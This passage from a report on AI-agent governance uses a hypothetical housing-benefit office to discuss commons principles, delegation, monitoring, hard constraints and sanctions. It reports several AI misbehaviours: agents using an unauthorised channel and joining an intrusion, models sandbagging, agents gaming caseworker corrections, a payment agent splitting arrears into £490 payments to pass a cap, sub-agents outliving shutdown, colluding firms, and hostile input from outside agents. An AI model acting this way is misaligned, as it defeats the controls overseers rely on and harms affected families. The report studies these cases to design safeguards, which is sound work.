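Three of the six principles were enough when members obeyed, so Pitt and colleagues go too far in concluding that the principles are necessary and sufficient for lasting institutions of this kind. Members also voted at every step, whereas the outside authority they replaced reviewed the allocation rule only every 50 steps. An authority that reviewed the rule more often might have done as well as voting. Finally, the programmers gave agents the ability to become more compliant after a penalty, so the simulation cannot show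 whether penalties would work on agents without that feature.

### Language models with a shared pool

Most current agents run on large language models, which learn from text and have no built-in rule about penalties. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti and colleagues (2024) used a simulation called GovSim to test whether groups of these agents could share a resource. Five agents fish a lake, graze a pasture or discharge waste into a river for up to twelve rounds. Each round, every agent privately chooses how much of the resource to take, and whatever remains doubles, up to a limit of 100 units. The resource collapses if it falls below 5 units.

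If five agents each take 10 units from a full pool of 100, the remaining 50 grow back to 100. If they each take 15, the remaining 25 grow back to only 50, and the same harvest in the next round would empty the pool.

All but the most powerful models failed to sustain the resource, and even the best had a survival rate below 54%. Communication between the agents was key to success. The researchers also tried giving the agents a hint about what would happen to the resource if everyone took more than a sustainable amount. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to an inability to reason about long-term consequences, and the hint supplies that reasoning. *Theory of Scene* (2026) therefore removes both the hint and the discussion from its version, as a harder test of whether agents can coordinate unaided.

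The 54% figure was measured on models from early 2024 and is a poor guide to what current models can do. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) points out that larger commercial models survived longer in the original experiment. Newer models might therefore do better, but research lags behind model releases. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for instance, still ran GovSim on GPT-4.1 and models of similar age.

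Results from related games give less reason for optimism. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* describes a 2025 experiment in which agents could pay to punish others who failed to contribute to a common fund. Reasoning models tended not to pay for punishment, and more often benefited from the fund without contributing. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites other experiments in which capable models failed to coordinate even when it cost them nothing. Better reasoning may help an agent foresee a collapse without making it willing to give something up to prevent one, so an office should not rely on its agents to discipline one another.

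### Which principles carry over to agents

Institutions for people often depend on lasting identities, reputations and reciprocity. AI agents that can be copied or replaced may lack these. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, therefore places accountability on an identifiable operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent.

A deeper difference is that the fraud-check agent loses nothing when the caseworkers run out of time, whereas a farmer who ruins the irrigation system loses her own crop. Cox and colleagues report an argument by Singleton and Taylor that Ostrom's successful cases were all communities of "mutually vulnerable actors", and that this mutual vulnerability explains why they could follow the principles at all.

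Several principles carry over because they do not depend on an agent's goals. One is clear boundaries, provided that the office admits a specific version of an agent and not just a name. Otherwise the vendor could replace the software without approval, or an operator could run ten copies and claim ten shares of a common budget. Local fit and monitoring also carry over. Monitoring agents may be easier than monitoring people because software can record each step. The monitors should answer to the caseworkers and tenants who are harmed by errors. The same people still need conflict resolution, even if the agents never dispute anything. Nesting also carries over, because one office cannot correct a fault in software that the vendor has also sold to forty others.

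Proportionality has to apply to the operator, because an agent bears no costs of its own. The benefit office could charge the vendor for the time caseworkers spend on false flags, which would give the vendor a reason to raise fewer of them.

Graduated sanctions need to be divided into those for the operator and those for the agent. Fines and lost contracts can deter an operator, whereas narrowing an agent's permissions step by step protects the tenants only by limiting what the agent can do. Resetting or renaming the agent must not erase the operator's record.

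The right to organise also belongs with people. Törnberg recalls that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI security evaluation found an unauthorised channel, divided up tasks and developed their own conventions. About 700 took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem was that these agents had organised themselves very effectively.

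Collective choice is largely untested for agents. Caseworkers and tenants have the same claim to a say in the rules as Ostrom's farmers did. It is much less clear whether an agent should vote, or whose view its vote would express if its operator can copy it. Some researchers are already letting agents govern a shared pool, as in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026). No one has shown that the combinations of principles Baggio and colleagues found in forests and irrigation systems work in an organisation of people and agents.

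### Principles written for agents

Törnberg proposes seven principles of his own, drawing on Ostrom, organisational theory and social epistemology (the study of how groups arrive at reliable knowledge). His main example is a scientific journal whose authors and reviewers are AI agents.

- *Reciprocal provision*: those who benefit from a common effort must contribute to it. An operator would earn credits for adequate reviews and spend them on submissions.
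- *Accountable and contestable authority*: editors keep their powers only while they perform well, record their reasons and face independent appeals.
- *Functional differentiation*: separate people or agents do jobs that need different standards. Whether a finding is sound is a separate decision from how much attention it deserves.
- *Epistemic pluralism*: reviewers come from different operators and, where possible, different families of models, and record their opinions before seeing anyone else's.
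- *Criticism and correction*: publication is provisional, and the journal rewards those who find errors.
- *Human direction*: people set the goals and the acceptable risks, and agents choose how to pursue them.
- *Institutional learning*: people monitor the effects of the rules and revise them.

The fourth principle fills a gap in Ostrom's list. Farmers who watch the same canal make their own observations, but two agents built on the same model may make the same mistake, so their agreement adds little evidence. If the benefit office had a second copy of the assessment agent check the first, the second copy would probably confirm most of the wrong refusals.

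Törnberg also expects his principles to have side effects. Credits may encourage superficial reviews or collusion, and promotion by performance may concentrate power among established editors. He presents the principles as hypotheses and suggests testing them by giving matched groups of agents different rules and comparing the results. No such comparison yet supports them. Törnberg designed and runs MoltJournal, a journal that applies five of the principles, and he declares this as a competing interest.

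Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues stay closer to Ostrom's subject in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. They use the term "artificial commons" for the finite resources that agents share, such as computing power, public databases and open-source code. They argue that agents that behave well individually can still do harm together, so researchers should test a model inside an institution as well as by itself.

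The paper concentrates on sanctions but does not recommend more punishment. For a sanction to work, according to the paper, participants must be able to understand it, see it as legitimate and proportionate, and have a way to reverse it. Suspending the fraud-check agent for a week would satisfy few of these conditions if nobody told the vendor which flags were wrong or how to get the agent reinstated. The paper offers a research agenda rather than results, and calls for repeated experiments that vary the models, the resource, the mix of participants, the method of enforcement and the ways of repairing cooperation after it breaks down.

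### Whether a commons is the right model

Ostrom's principles are awkward to apply in a hierarchical organisation. The farmers she studied made many of their own rules, and no employer could dismiss them. In a company, the owners can exclude whom they like and managers set the rules, so collective choice and the right to organise may be absent by design. Cox and colleagues looked only at communities. They are unsure whether the principles apply at other scales, though they think proportionality, conflict resolution, participation and nesting plausibly might.

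Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, offers a reply. A hierarchy does not remove the conflict between what is good for a part of the firm and what is good for the whole. He expresses this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

*w̄* Δ*π̄* = Cov(*w*ᵍ, *π*ᵍ) + E[Cov(*w*ᵢᵍ, *π*ᵢᵍ)]

Here *π* is performance and *w* is fitness, roughly how much a group *g*, or a member *i* within it, spreads or gains influence. The first term covers selection between groups and the second covers selection within them. Suppose managers copy whichever agent closes claims fastest, and the fastest agents make the most errors. The second term is then negative, and average performance falls unless the better departments grow fast enough to compensate. Harré treats Ostrom's principles as ways of changing the incentives and interactions inside the firm so that members benefit from cooperating.

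This theoretical argument shows that a firm can have the kind of problem Ostrom studied, but not that her solutions work there. Managers can also ration the resource, which a fishing village may be unable to do. Where a manager knows how much reviewing time there is and can limit the number of flags, a cap is simpler than self-government.

The case for participation is stronger where the manager learns of problems too late. Cox and colleagues say collective choice is valuable partly because local users can easily get first-hand information, especially when conditions change. If a new version of the fraud-check agent starts raising bad flags, caseworkers who read the files could notice within days, while the manager might wait months for the tribunal's figures. This delay is a practical reason to let caseworkers reduce the number of flags themselves, even if they decide little else.

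## Dividing work and authority

Letting caseworkers reduce the number of flags would give them some of the authority the vendor now holds. The benefit office must likewise decide what each of its agents may read, propose, commit and delegate. Reading means accessing data. A proposal, such as a draft refusal, has no effect until somebody else accepts it. An agent commits when its act takes effect without anyone's approval, for example when it sends a letter or changes a payment. It delegates when it passes part of its task to another agent or a person.

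Anyone who listed these four powers for each agent would probably have noticed that the payment agent can reduce a benefit to a few pounds without a caseworker confirming it.

### Criteria for delegation

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a conceptual paper from Google DeepMind, lists eleven characteristics of a task that affect how to delegate it. Three matter most for the benefit office: how easily someone can undo the act, how much harm an error does, and how easily someone can check the result. The office also needs to consider a fourth, time pressure, which is not on the paper's list.

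*Reversibility* depends on how soon the office notices the mistake. The payment agent can restart a stopped payment in seconds, but if the rent fell due in the meantime, the family may already have an eviction notice, which the agent cannot withdraw.

*Size of harm* depends on who bears it and how often it happens. A wrong award costs the office money, some of which it can recover, but a family that is wrongly refused may lose its home. Small errors also add up. A £2 mistake in each of a week's 4,000 claims comes to £8,000.

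*Ease of checking* determines how much work supervision takes. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a delegator can rely on automatic checks where results are easy to verify, but otherwise needs a delegate it trusts or labour-intensive oversight. A program can redo the arithmetic of an entitlement, but a person has to look at a mother's shifts over several months to judge whether her income in one month was normal.

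*Time pressure* can be a reason for more delegation or for less. A family waiting for its first payment suffers every day that its claim waits for approval. But an agent can do a lot of damage before anyone has time to step in. Where both risks are serious, the office could let the agent take whichever action would do less harm if wrong. That usually means continuing to pay while a caseworker checks, which the office's current rules do not allow.

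| Agent | Can the office undo the act? | Harm from an error | Ease of checking | Time pressure | Suggested authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Yes, until a decision relies on the record | Small at first, but other agents reuse the figures | Easy for missing documents, hard for irregular income | Low | Read applications; commit requests for documents; propose a figure for irregular income; delegate the reading of single documents |
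| Assessment | An award in part; a refusal only until the rent is due | Money for a wrong award, possibly a home for a wrong refusal | Easy for arithmetic, hard for unusual households | Fourteen-day limit | Read claim files; commit awards; propose refusals; delegate nothing |
| Payment | A payment in part; a stop or reduction only until the rent is due | Large for a stop or reduction | Easy, by comparing the payment with the decision | High just before rent day | Read decisions and bank details; commit payments that match an award; propose stops and reductions; delegate nothing |
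| Fraud check | Yes, until somebody acts on the flag | Small, unless others treat the flag as a verdict | Hard, because it takes an investigation | Low | Read declared incomes and tax records; propose flags with reasons; commit and delegate nothing |

The assessment agent gets more authority over awards than over refusals, although it uses the same file and the same reasoning for both. Authority should therefore be set for each action rather than for a whole agent. The table also involves value judgements, so a council more worried about fraud might want a caseworker to approve large awards as well.

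### Singapore's framework

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends a similar exercise before an organisation deploys an agent. The government launched it on 22 January 2026, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement by the digital ministry (MDDI). IMDA revised the framework in May after comments from more than 60 companies.

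The framework has four parts, and the one that applies at this stage is to "assess and bound the risks upfront". The organisation first asks whether the task suits an agent, because a program with fixed rules may do it better. The office's entitlement arithmetic is an obvious candidate for such a program. If an agent is suitable, the organisation limits the agent's tools, permissions and access to other systems, and gives it an identity so that people can trace what it did.

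IMDA treats risk as a combination of severity and likelihood. Severity depends on how much error the task tolerates, what sensitive data and outside systems the agent can reach, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether anyone can reverse the changes. Likelihood rises with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and exposure to outside systems. The May revision added two factors: the complexity of the whole system and the use of agents that an outside party provides or operates. Both factors apply to the benefit office.

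The framework also distinguishes an agent's action-space (the range of things it can do) from its autonomy (how far it decides for itself how to pursue a goal). The fraud-check agent can do little except raise a flag, but it largely decides for itself when to raise one. Removing more of its tools would achieve almost nothing, but a stricter rule on what justifies a flag might help. Human involvement can range from approving every action, to approving only significant or only critical ones, to auditing afterwards.

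In one of the framework's case studies, the automation firm Dayos put this into practice by scoring each type of internal IT request on how severe a mistake would be, how easily it could be reversed, and whether a person could realistically review the work. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, though a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix for an engineer to approve. It does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, but the case study gives no error rates. Mistakes in resetting a password are also easier to correct than a wrong decision to refuse a family.

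IMDA assigns no weights to its factors, so two offices could follow the framework carefully and still give the same agent different powers.

### Where the comparison with employees holds

Tomašev and colleagues take several ideas from organisations' long experience of delegating to people. The *principal-agent problem* arises when one party, the principal, delegates a task to another whose interests differ. The delegate, whom economists call the agent even if it is a person or a firm, may put its own interests first or withhold information. The benefit office has this problem with its vendor, which would look bad if it missed a fraud but faces no penalty for wrongly flagging one.

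The office's software has a related problem. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, although they cite experiments in which models deliberately underperformed on tests. A simpler problem arises when designers give an agent an incomplete objective, which it then meets in ways they did not want. The assessment agent learns from caseworkers' corrections, so it learns to make decisions that caseworkers don't correct, which on Friday afternoons includes almost all decisions.

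*Span of control* is the number of subordinates one manager can supervise effectively. With software, it makes more sense to count decisions, since one agent can make thousands. Reading every flagged claim would take 100 hours a week, about 23% of the caseworkers' working time, and the office allows 36 hours. Refusals of unflagged claims would need still more time under the table above. Without those hours, the office needs fewer flags or more staff, because requiring approval doesn't protect anyone if nobody has time to review the claims. How well people review when they have enough time is a separate problem.

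An *authority gradient* is a gap in rank, experience or ability that hinders communication. The term comes from aviation, and researchers have since studied the same problem in medicine. A senior person may overestimate what a junior knows and give incomplete instructions, and the junior may not dare to object. AI agents could have a similar problem because many tend to agree with whoever instructs them. Tomašev and colleagues add the idea of a "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. In a chain of agents, each may pass on a harmful request because it breaks no explicit rule. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question ambiguous requests or ask a person, but a benefit office could not use an agent that questioned all 4,000 claims.

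In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain that several of the practices organisations use with employees can also be used with AI agents. Organisations can give each role only the permissions it needs, prevent one participant from both starting and approving an important action, keep records and investigate suppliers.

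Other practices rely on facts about people that may not hold for agents. Agents aren't subject to dismissal or personal liability, and they may act too fast for a supervisor to intervene. Employees also pick up standards of conduct that aren't in their instructions, which an agent may not know. Separating duties between agents is less effective too. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same answer about 60% of the time. Two caseworkers can also share a prejudice, but a manager can usually find a third who doesn't.

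### Chains of delegation

When one agent passes work to another, authority can spread further than anyone intended. Suppose the fraud-check agent is not allowed to stop payments but can send messages to the payment agent, which is. If the payment agent treats a message as a valid order without proof that anyone authorised it, the fraud-check agent can in effect stop payments. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem. Reid and colleagues recommend that each delegate receive less authority than its delegator, limited to the task, and that agents check their authority again before every important action.

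Sub-agents can also keep running after the agent that started them has stopped. The intake agent might start thirty copies to read documents on a busy day. If the manager then switches it off because it is asking tenants for the wrong documents, the copies could keep sending letters. Reid and colleagues suggest that shutting down an agent should also shut down its sub-agents. In case that fails, they suggest time limits and a cap on the number of sub-agents.

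Information can also get lost between agents. Reid and colleagues report one study in which roughly a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination, including agents that withheld information or failed to ask for it. They recommend fixed fields instead of free text. If the intake agent had been required to fill in a field for how many months an income figure covered, the assessment agent would have received "1" along with the figure from the mother's unusually good month. A blank field could stop the process until somebody supplied the answer.

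People can receive work through these chains. The fraud-check agent, for example, in effect assigns the caseworkers their Friday reviews. Tomašev and colleagues note that a growing number of studies of ride-hailing and logistics link management by algorithm to stress and worse jobs.

### An experiment with teams of agents

Narrow jobs make permissions easier to control, and IMDA advises against building a single all-powerful agent. But dividing the work may have drawbacks. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of agents with a single agent built on the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models used in their main tests. Each "AI Organization" consisted entirely of software agents with their own roles and a shared goal.

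Ten of the twelve tasks took place in a simulated consultancy, where managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails and produced a proposal for a client. The researchers based each task on conduct that a US federal agency had penalised. In one, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25% and pointed out that its most profitable customers were often poorer households and certain minorities, who tended to extend their loans and pay late fees.

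The other two tasks went to a software team with a project manager and several coders. One was to recommend news articles that would attract the most views, using data in which false stories tended to be more popular. The other was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treatment cost eight times as much as discharge.

For the consultancy, a language model scored each proposal's business value under six headings and its ethics under eight. The ethics headings came from Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes how its models should behave, so the ethics score measures adherence to that document and not ethics in general. For the software, the researchers measured results directly. They based the business scores on total views and the average cost per patient, and the ethics scores on the share of false articles and the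 share of missed sepsis cases. They ran each consultancy task 15 times and each software task 50 times.

The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1, for two versions of Claude.

| Setting | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommendations | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
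| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With Opus 4.1, teams did better for the business than single agents and worse on ethics in all three settings. Single agents refused consultancy tasks more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but excluding refusals narrowed the ethics gap by only about 22%, from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale. The remaining gap was still very large, at about 1.6 standard deviations (Cohen's *d* = 1.59).

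The researchers also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals by their likely effects if a client carried them out, regardless of how cautiously they were worded. The raters did not know which proposals came from teams. They gave the teams' proposals an average of 0.38 and the single agents' 0.72, compared with the language model's ratings of 0.42 and 0.85. People therefore also rated the teams lower, but the effect size was about half as large (*d* = 0.87 against 1.74). The raters were crowdworkers, not specialists in ethics.

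Looking for an explanation in the transcripts, Shen and colleagues found that a single agent saw the whole problem and always considered the ethics. In the teams, agents with broad roles raised concerns, but those with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, did not. Teams tended to lose a constraint unless somebody had written it into the sub-task. Objections often had no effect because other agents ignored the objectors and then left them off later emails. In one run of the news task, a coder who had written a balanced ranking system approved a colleague's script that maximised misinformation.

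The responses to the bank's request show the difference. One agent working alone refused to help exploit vulnerable customers and proposed financial education and clearer fees. A team proposed concentrating on areas where households earned less than $45,000. When its members raised ethical concerns, the team added paperwork to defend the bank against regulators.

The gap is better established than this explanation, which depends on the researchers' reading of the transcripts. With Opus 4.5, the gap nearly closed in two of the three settings but stayed the same for news recommendations. OpenAI's models showed no general gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics with or without a team, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format. These models all date from 2025, so an office would have to test the ones it uses.

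Even so, the experiment suggests giving agents separate permissions but the same constraints. The office could give each agent only the tools for its own job but tell all four that a qualifying family must not lose its benefit. Any agent's objection should also reach a person who can halt the claim, and the office should test the four agents together. Changing the reporting lines would probably help less, since the researchers found that structure and size made little difference across 90 teams. They also report that simple review steps did not close the gap.

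Nobody has shown that repeating the constraints to every agent would close the gap. The teams also included no people. A caseworker might notice what the agents missed, or she might assume that someone else had dealt with it, as people in groups often do.

### Agents from other organisations

The benefit office can give new instructions to its own agents but not to other people's. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations accept shared rules, or agents interact in an open environment with no common authority. Much of their advice on the last two is preparation for the future. Few of the companies they consulted in mid-2026 were deliberately building systems of connected agents, even internally.

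They treat an agent that a vendor runs for an organisation as jointly deployed by the two, but still count this as governance by a single organisation. Classifying the benefit office's agent this way would overstate the office's control, because the vendor can veto changes to the risk score and release new versions without a test. To have the authority that this category assumes, the office would need a contract that lets it change the score, reject new versions and switch the agent off. Who pays when the vendor's agent causes harm is a separate question.

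Some outside agents may arrive uninvited. A tenant might use an AI assistant to fill in the application, and the intake agent would then be dealing with unknown software through a form designed for people. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to assume that any unknown agent may be hostile, however cooperative it seems, and to limit what their own agents can do in response. The office should still accept these applications, since a tenant may need the help. The intake agent can treat the contents as claims to verify, never as instructions.

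Shared rules help when the other organisation is known. Suppose the tax authority sets up an agent to answer questions about tenants' earnings. One agent might use "income" to mean last month's pay and the other a yearly average, and each would fill in the field correctly by its own definition. The two organisations would have to agree on a definition beforehand. They would also need a way to join their records, because neither could see what happened on the other's side. The office could not take back personal data once its agent had sent it.

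Commitments between organisations are also hard to reverse. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises a purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, then lowers the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The company then has to use the marketplace's dispute process. Checking the limit again at purchase would have prevented this, and a cooling-off period would have given the company time to cancel.

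## Writing rules and making them bind

Spending limits and cooling-off periods protect an organisation only if its agents keep to them. Suppose the benefit office wants a caseworker to approve every one-off payment above £500, such as a payment of arrears. It could write this rule into the payment agent's instructions. It could also impose a hard constraint, called regimentation in the technical literature, by changing the payment system so that a larger payment fails without a caseworker's approval. Or it could rely on enforcement, where the agent is still able to make such payments without approval, but the office checks the records and attaches consequences to any breach.

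### Instructions, hard constraints and enforcement

Instructions are the easiest of these to put in place. A manager can write one in a minute and revise it the next day, and it can cover matters that are hard to define, such as how to treat a month of unusual income. But an instruction is only one part of a language model's input, and the rest, including the model's goal, also affects what the model does. According to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), prompting makes harmful sequences of actions less likely but does not rule them out. Failures are also easy to miss, since a forbidden payment of £700 looks like any other payment until somebody checks it.

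A hard constraint does not depend on the agent's cooperation. It takes engineering time to build, and it blocks some acts the office would have allowed. If a family needs £900 on a Friday evening to avoid eviction, the system rejects the payment even though any caseworker would approve it. The family would soon tell the office about that failure. But if the agent does harm by a route the constraint does not cover, there may be no complaint or error message.

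Enforcement leaves room for judgement after a breach, so the office could excuse the £900 payment. It is often the most expensive option to run, because somebody has to look for breaches, decide which are genuine and impose the consequences. It also does not prevent the damage from the first breach. The records show only the breaches that were detected, so a month with no recorded breaches may mean either that the agents behaved well or that the monitoring is poor.

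### A cap that £490 payments satisfy

Say the office builds the £500 limit into the payment system, and a family that wins its appeal is due £2,940 in arrears. The system rejects the payment. To clear the claim, the agent tries a smaller amount and ends up sending six payments of £490, each within the limit. The agent may not have been trying to evade the limit, since trying a smaller amount after a rejection is ordinary problem-solving. This family was entitled to the money, but the agent could overpay a household in the same way if the intake agent had mixed up two records.

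The cap fails because it applies to each payment separately. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* describes ordinary access control as a function that equals 0 if the type of action is on the agent's permitted list and 1 if it is not. The function does not take into account what the agent has already done. A cumulative cap fixes this, for example by limiting one-off payments on any claim to £1,000 within thirty days. Two payments of £490 total £980, but a third would bring the total to £1,470, so the system stops it and refers it to a caseworker.

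A cumulative cap is harder to build than a cap on each payment. The system has to add up payments by claim, not by bank account, because the agent may pay part of the money to the landlord. It has to check the total and record the new payment in one step, or two copies of the agent could both find the same allowance unused and spend it twice. The office also needs a limit on the agent's total payments across all claims. Wrong payments of £490 to each of 200 households would cost £98,000 without exceeding the cap on any claim.

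### Electronic institutions

Computer scientists had to choose between constraint and enforcement long before agents ran on language models. In the early 2000s, some built electronic institutions, software environments in which agents take defined roles and exchange specified kinds of message. A designer could write the roles and rules in a tool called ISLANDER, and a system called AMELI applied them while the agents ran.

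*Governing Agents on the Web* (Charpenay, Baldoni and colleagues, 2023) discusses Carrel, a design for allocating donated organs in Spain. Each hospital that needs an organ has a software agent representing it. In the original design, "governor" agents prevented the hospitals' agents from breaking the rules. The paper considers a version in which the agents can break them, as hospitals can in reality, for example by giving false information to improve a patient's chances. A governor can check that a message has the right form but usually not that it is true.

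In one example, a norm forbids a hospital to accept an organ after receiving an offer of a better match. A program records each request and offer, along with the quality of the match. When an offer arrives, the program creates an expectation that the hospital will never confirm a worse one for the same request. If it does, the program records a violation, and the institution gains the power to withdraw the hospital's certificate, without which the hospital cannot confirm any offer. The sanction is therefore itself a hard constraint. Many sanctions on software work this way, because somebody must be able to take something away from the agent whether or not it agrees.

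This worked example comes from a paper of speculative ideas, and no hospital has tested it. But it shows that to detect a violation, a program needs a record of the relevant acts and a rule precise enough to compare with that record. A rule like "Treat tenants fairly" is too vague for that comparison.

### Norms between two parties

A program that tracks norms also needs a record of who owes what to whom. Singh (2013), in *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems*, worked out these obligations for the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a thirty-year project in which laboratories and universities share instruments they own separately. Its participants are peers, so none can give the others orders.

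Each of Singh's norms has a subject, who bears it, an object, to whom the subject owes it, a context (the organisation in which it applies), a condition and a result. In the benefit office, for example, the office might commit to a tenant, under the council's rules, to pay the arrears within two days if a caseworker reverses a refusal. Crawford and Ostrom's grammar would identify the office as the party that must pay. Singh's version also identifies the tenant as the party owed the payment, so the tenant can complain about a breach or release the office from the commitment. If the office itself cancels the commitment, it risks violating it.

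The commitment is conditional until a caseworker reverses the refusal, and then it is in force. It ends when the office pays or the two days run out, and the program then checks whether the condition held and whether the result came about. The table shows the outcome of these checks for three types of norm. A dash means the norm was neither satisfied nor violated.

| Did the condition hold? | Did the result come about? | Commitment | Authorisation | Prohibition |
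|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | – | – | – |
| No | Yes | Satisfied | Violated | – |
| Yes | No | Violated | – | Satisfied |
| Yes | Yes | Satisfied | Satisfied | Violated |

Singh's two other types of norm are sanctions and powers. A sanction is a norm whose condition is usually the violation of another norm. Compensation works similarly. For example, the council could commit to the tenant that it will cover the landlord's late fee if the office violates its commitment to pay within two days.

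A power is the ability to change other people's rights and duties, which is different from permission to do so. In Singh's example, a system administrator can admit members by creating accounts but must not do so without approval from the membership department. If she creates one anyway, the account works, but the organisation may later revoke it and punish her. The payment agent has the same kind of power to reduce payments. If the office forbids the agent to use that power but doesn't remove it, any reduction the agent makes still takes effect, and a family is short of money until somebody notices.

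Singh suggests dividing the work between constraint and enforcement. Software blocks every unauthorised act inside the organisation's own systems. It cannot control acts outside those systems, so the organisation prohibits them and attaches a sanction. For instance, the benefit office can block a payment, but it can only forbid the vendor from using tenants' records to train other products.

Enforcement can also allow for good reasons to break a rule. In one of Singh's scenarios, a researcher who must not publish shared findings alone tells the press about a severe algal bloom hidden below the surface of a bay. She is excused in the sanctioning process because she acted to protect public health. A hard constraint would have prevented her from warning the public.

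### The Institutional AI proposal

Language models have revived interest in these designs. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Institutional AI* that training and prompting cannot guarantee good conduct when agents have strong incentives to misbehave. They propose an external layer of rules that changes those incentives. In Crawford and Ostrom's grammar, they regard a prompt as a norm, because it has no "or else" (a penalty for breaking it), and their own system as a set of rules.

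The system centres on a governance graph, a diagram of the standings an agent can have and the moves allowed between them. An agent might move from active to warned, then fined, then suspended, and return to active after a period of good conduct. A public file called the manifest lists the standings, the triggers for each move and the penalties. One program, the Oracle, looks for violations in public records, and another, the Controller, applies the consequences but can make only the moves that the manifest allows.

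The simplest graph has two standings, active and suspended, and about three settings to choose, but it treats a small anomaly like a deliberate fraud. Pierucci and colleagues add that occasional suspension may not deter an aggressive agent. Adding a warning stage brings the number of settings to about nine, and a stage for fines adds more. Graphs with more stages are a form of the graduated sanctions that Ostrom found in successful commons.

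Sanctions work by changing payoffs. If *u*(*a*) is what an agent gains from an act and *S*(*a*) is the sanction for it, the agent ends up with *u*(*a*) − *S*(*a*). Breaking a rule leaves the agent worse off if *S* is greater than the gain from breaking it. Pierucci and colleagues rely on formal sanctions alone because AI agents may lack the inner motives that make norms work among people. Agents without those motives may not care about a fine either.

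### The Cournot experiment

*Institutional AI*, a companion paper with the same main title, tested the proposal in January 2026 (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). It simulated a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms, each run by a language model, could make two products. The paper based the market on a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which each firm could make one of the products more cheaply than its rival. The firms in that experiment soon divided the market without any instruction to collude, each leaving one product almost entirely to the other.

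Lin and colleagues' figures show why this is tempting. Two firms can make the same two products, and each firm makes a different one more cheaply, for $40 a unit instead of $50. A product's price in dollars is 100 − *Q*/2, where *Q* is the total number of units the two firms make of it. If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, the price is about $63, and each firm earns $1,444 a round. If each makes only its cheaper product, it can make 60 units, sell them at $70 and earn $1,800. Customers then pay nearly $7 more per unit.

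The two firms could not talk to each other. In each round, they saw past quantities, prices, profits and market shares, along with their own notes from earlier rounds. Their prompts instructed them to maximise long-run profit. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes:

- *No rules*: the firms received only the basic prompt.
- *Written ban*: the prompt also prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting output to raise prices. It mentioned possible monitoring but attached no penalty, and it again asked each firm to maximise its own profit.
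- *Monitoring and sanctions*: the Oracle and Controller operated, and each firm received a notice every round with its standing, its penalties and advice on how to recover.

The Oracle was a program with fixed thresholds, not a language model. It checked for four signals: both firms changing output sharply in the same direction, their quantities staying unusually similar for several rounds, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product.

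A firm first received a warning, which cost nothing. If the signals persisted, the Controller fined it 35% of its profit for the round, rising to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. The last step was suspension, which barred the firm from producing for a fixed period, such as five rounds. A firm that improved for two consecutive rounds earned a credit, which it could use to lower its fine by one level, but it got no relief while either product remained too concentrated.

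The researchers measured collusion in tiers from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how far specialisation and market concentration exceeded the levels expected under competition. They tested three models, each playing against itself, and three mixed pairs. Each of the six configurations ran 15 times under each regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime.

| Models running the two firms | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring and sanctions |
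|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast, both firms | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 Mini, both firms | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, both firms | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
| **Mean tier, all runs** | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| **Runs with severe collusion** | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

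The written ban made little difference on average, though it seems to have helped with Grok-4 Fast and made matters worse with GPT-5 Mini. Monitoring and sanctions reduced the mean tier in all six configurations. Runs of the same configuration tend to resemble one another, so the more cautious statistical test treats the experiment as six comparisons instead of 90. Even then, a result this consistent would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

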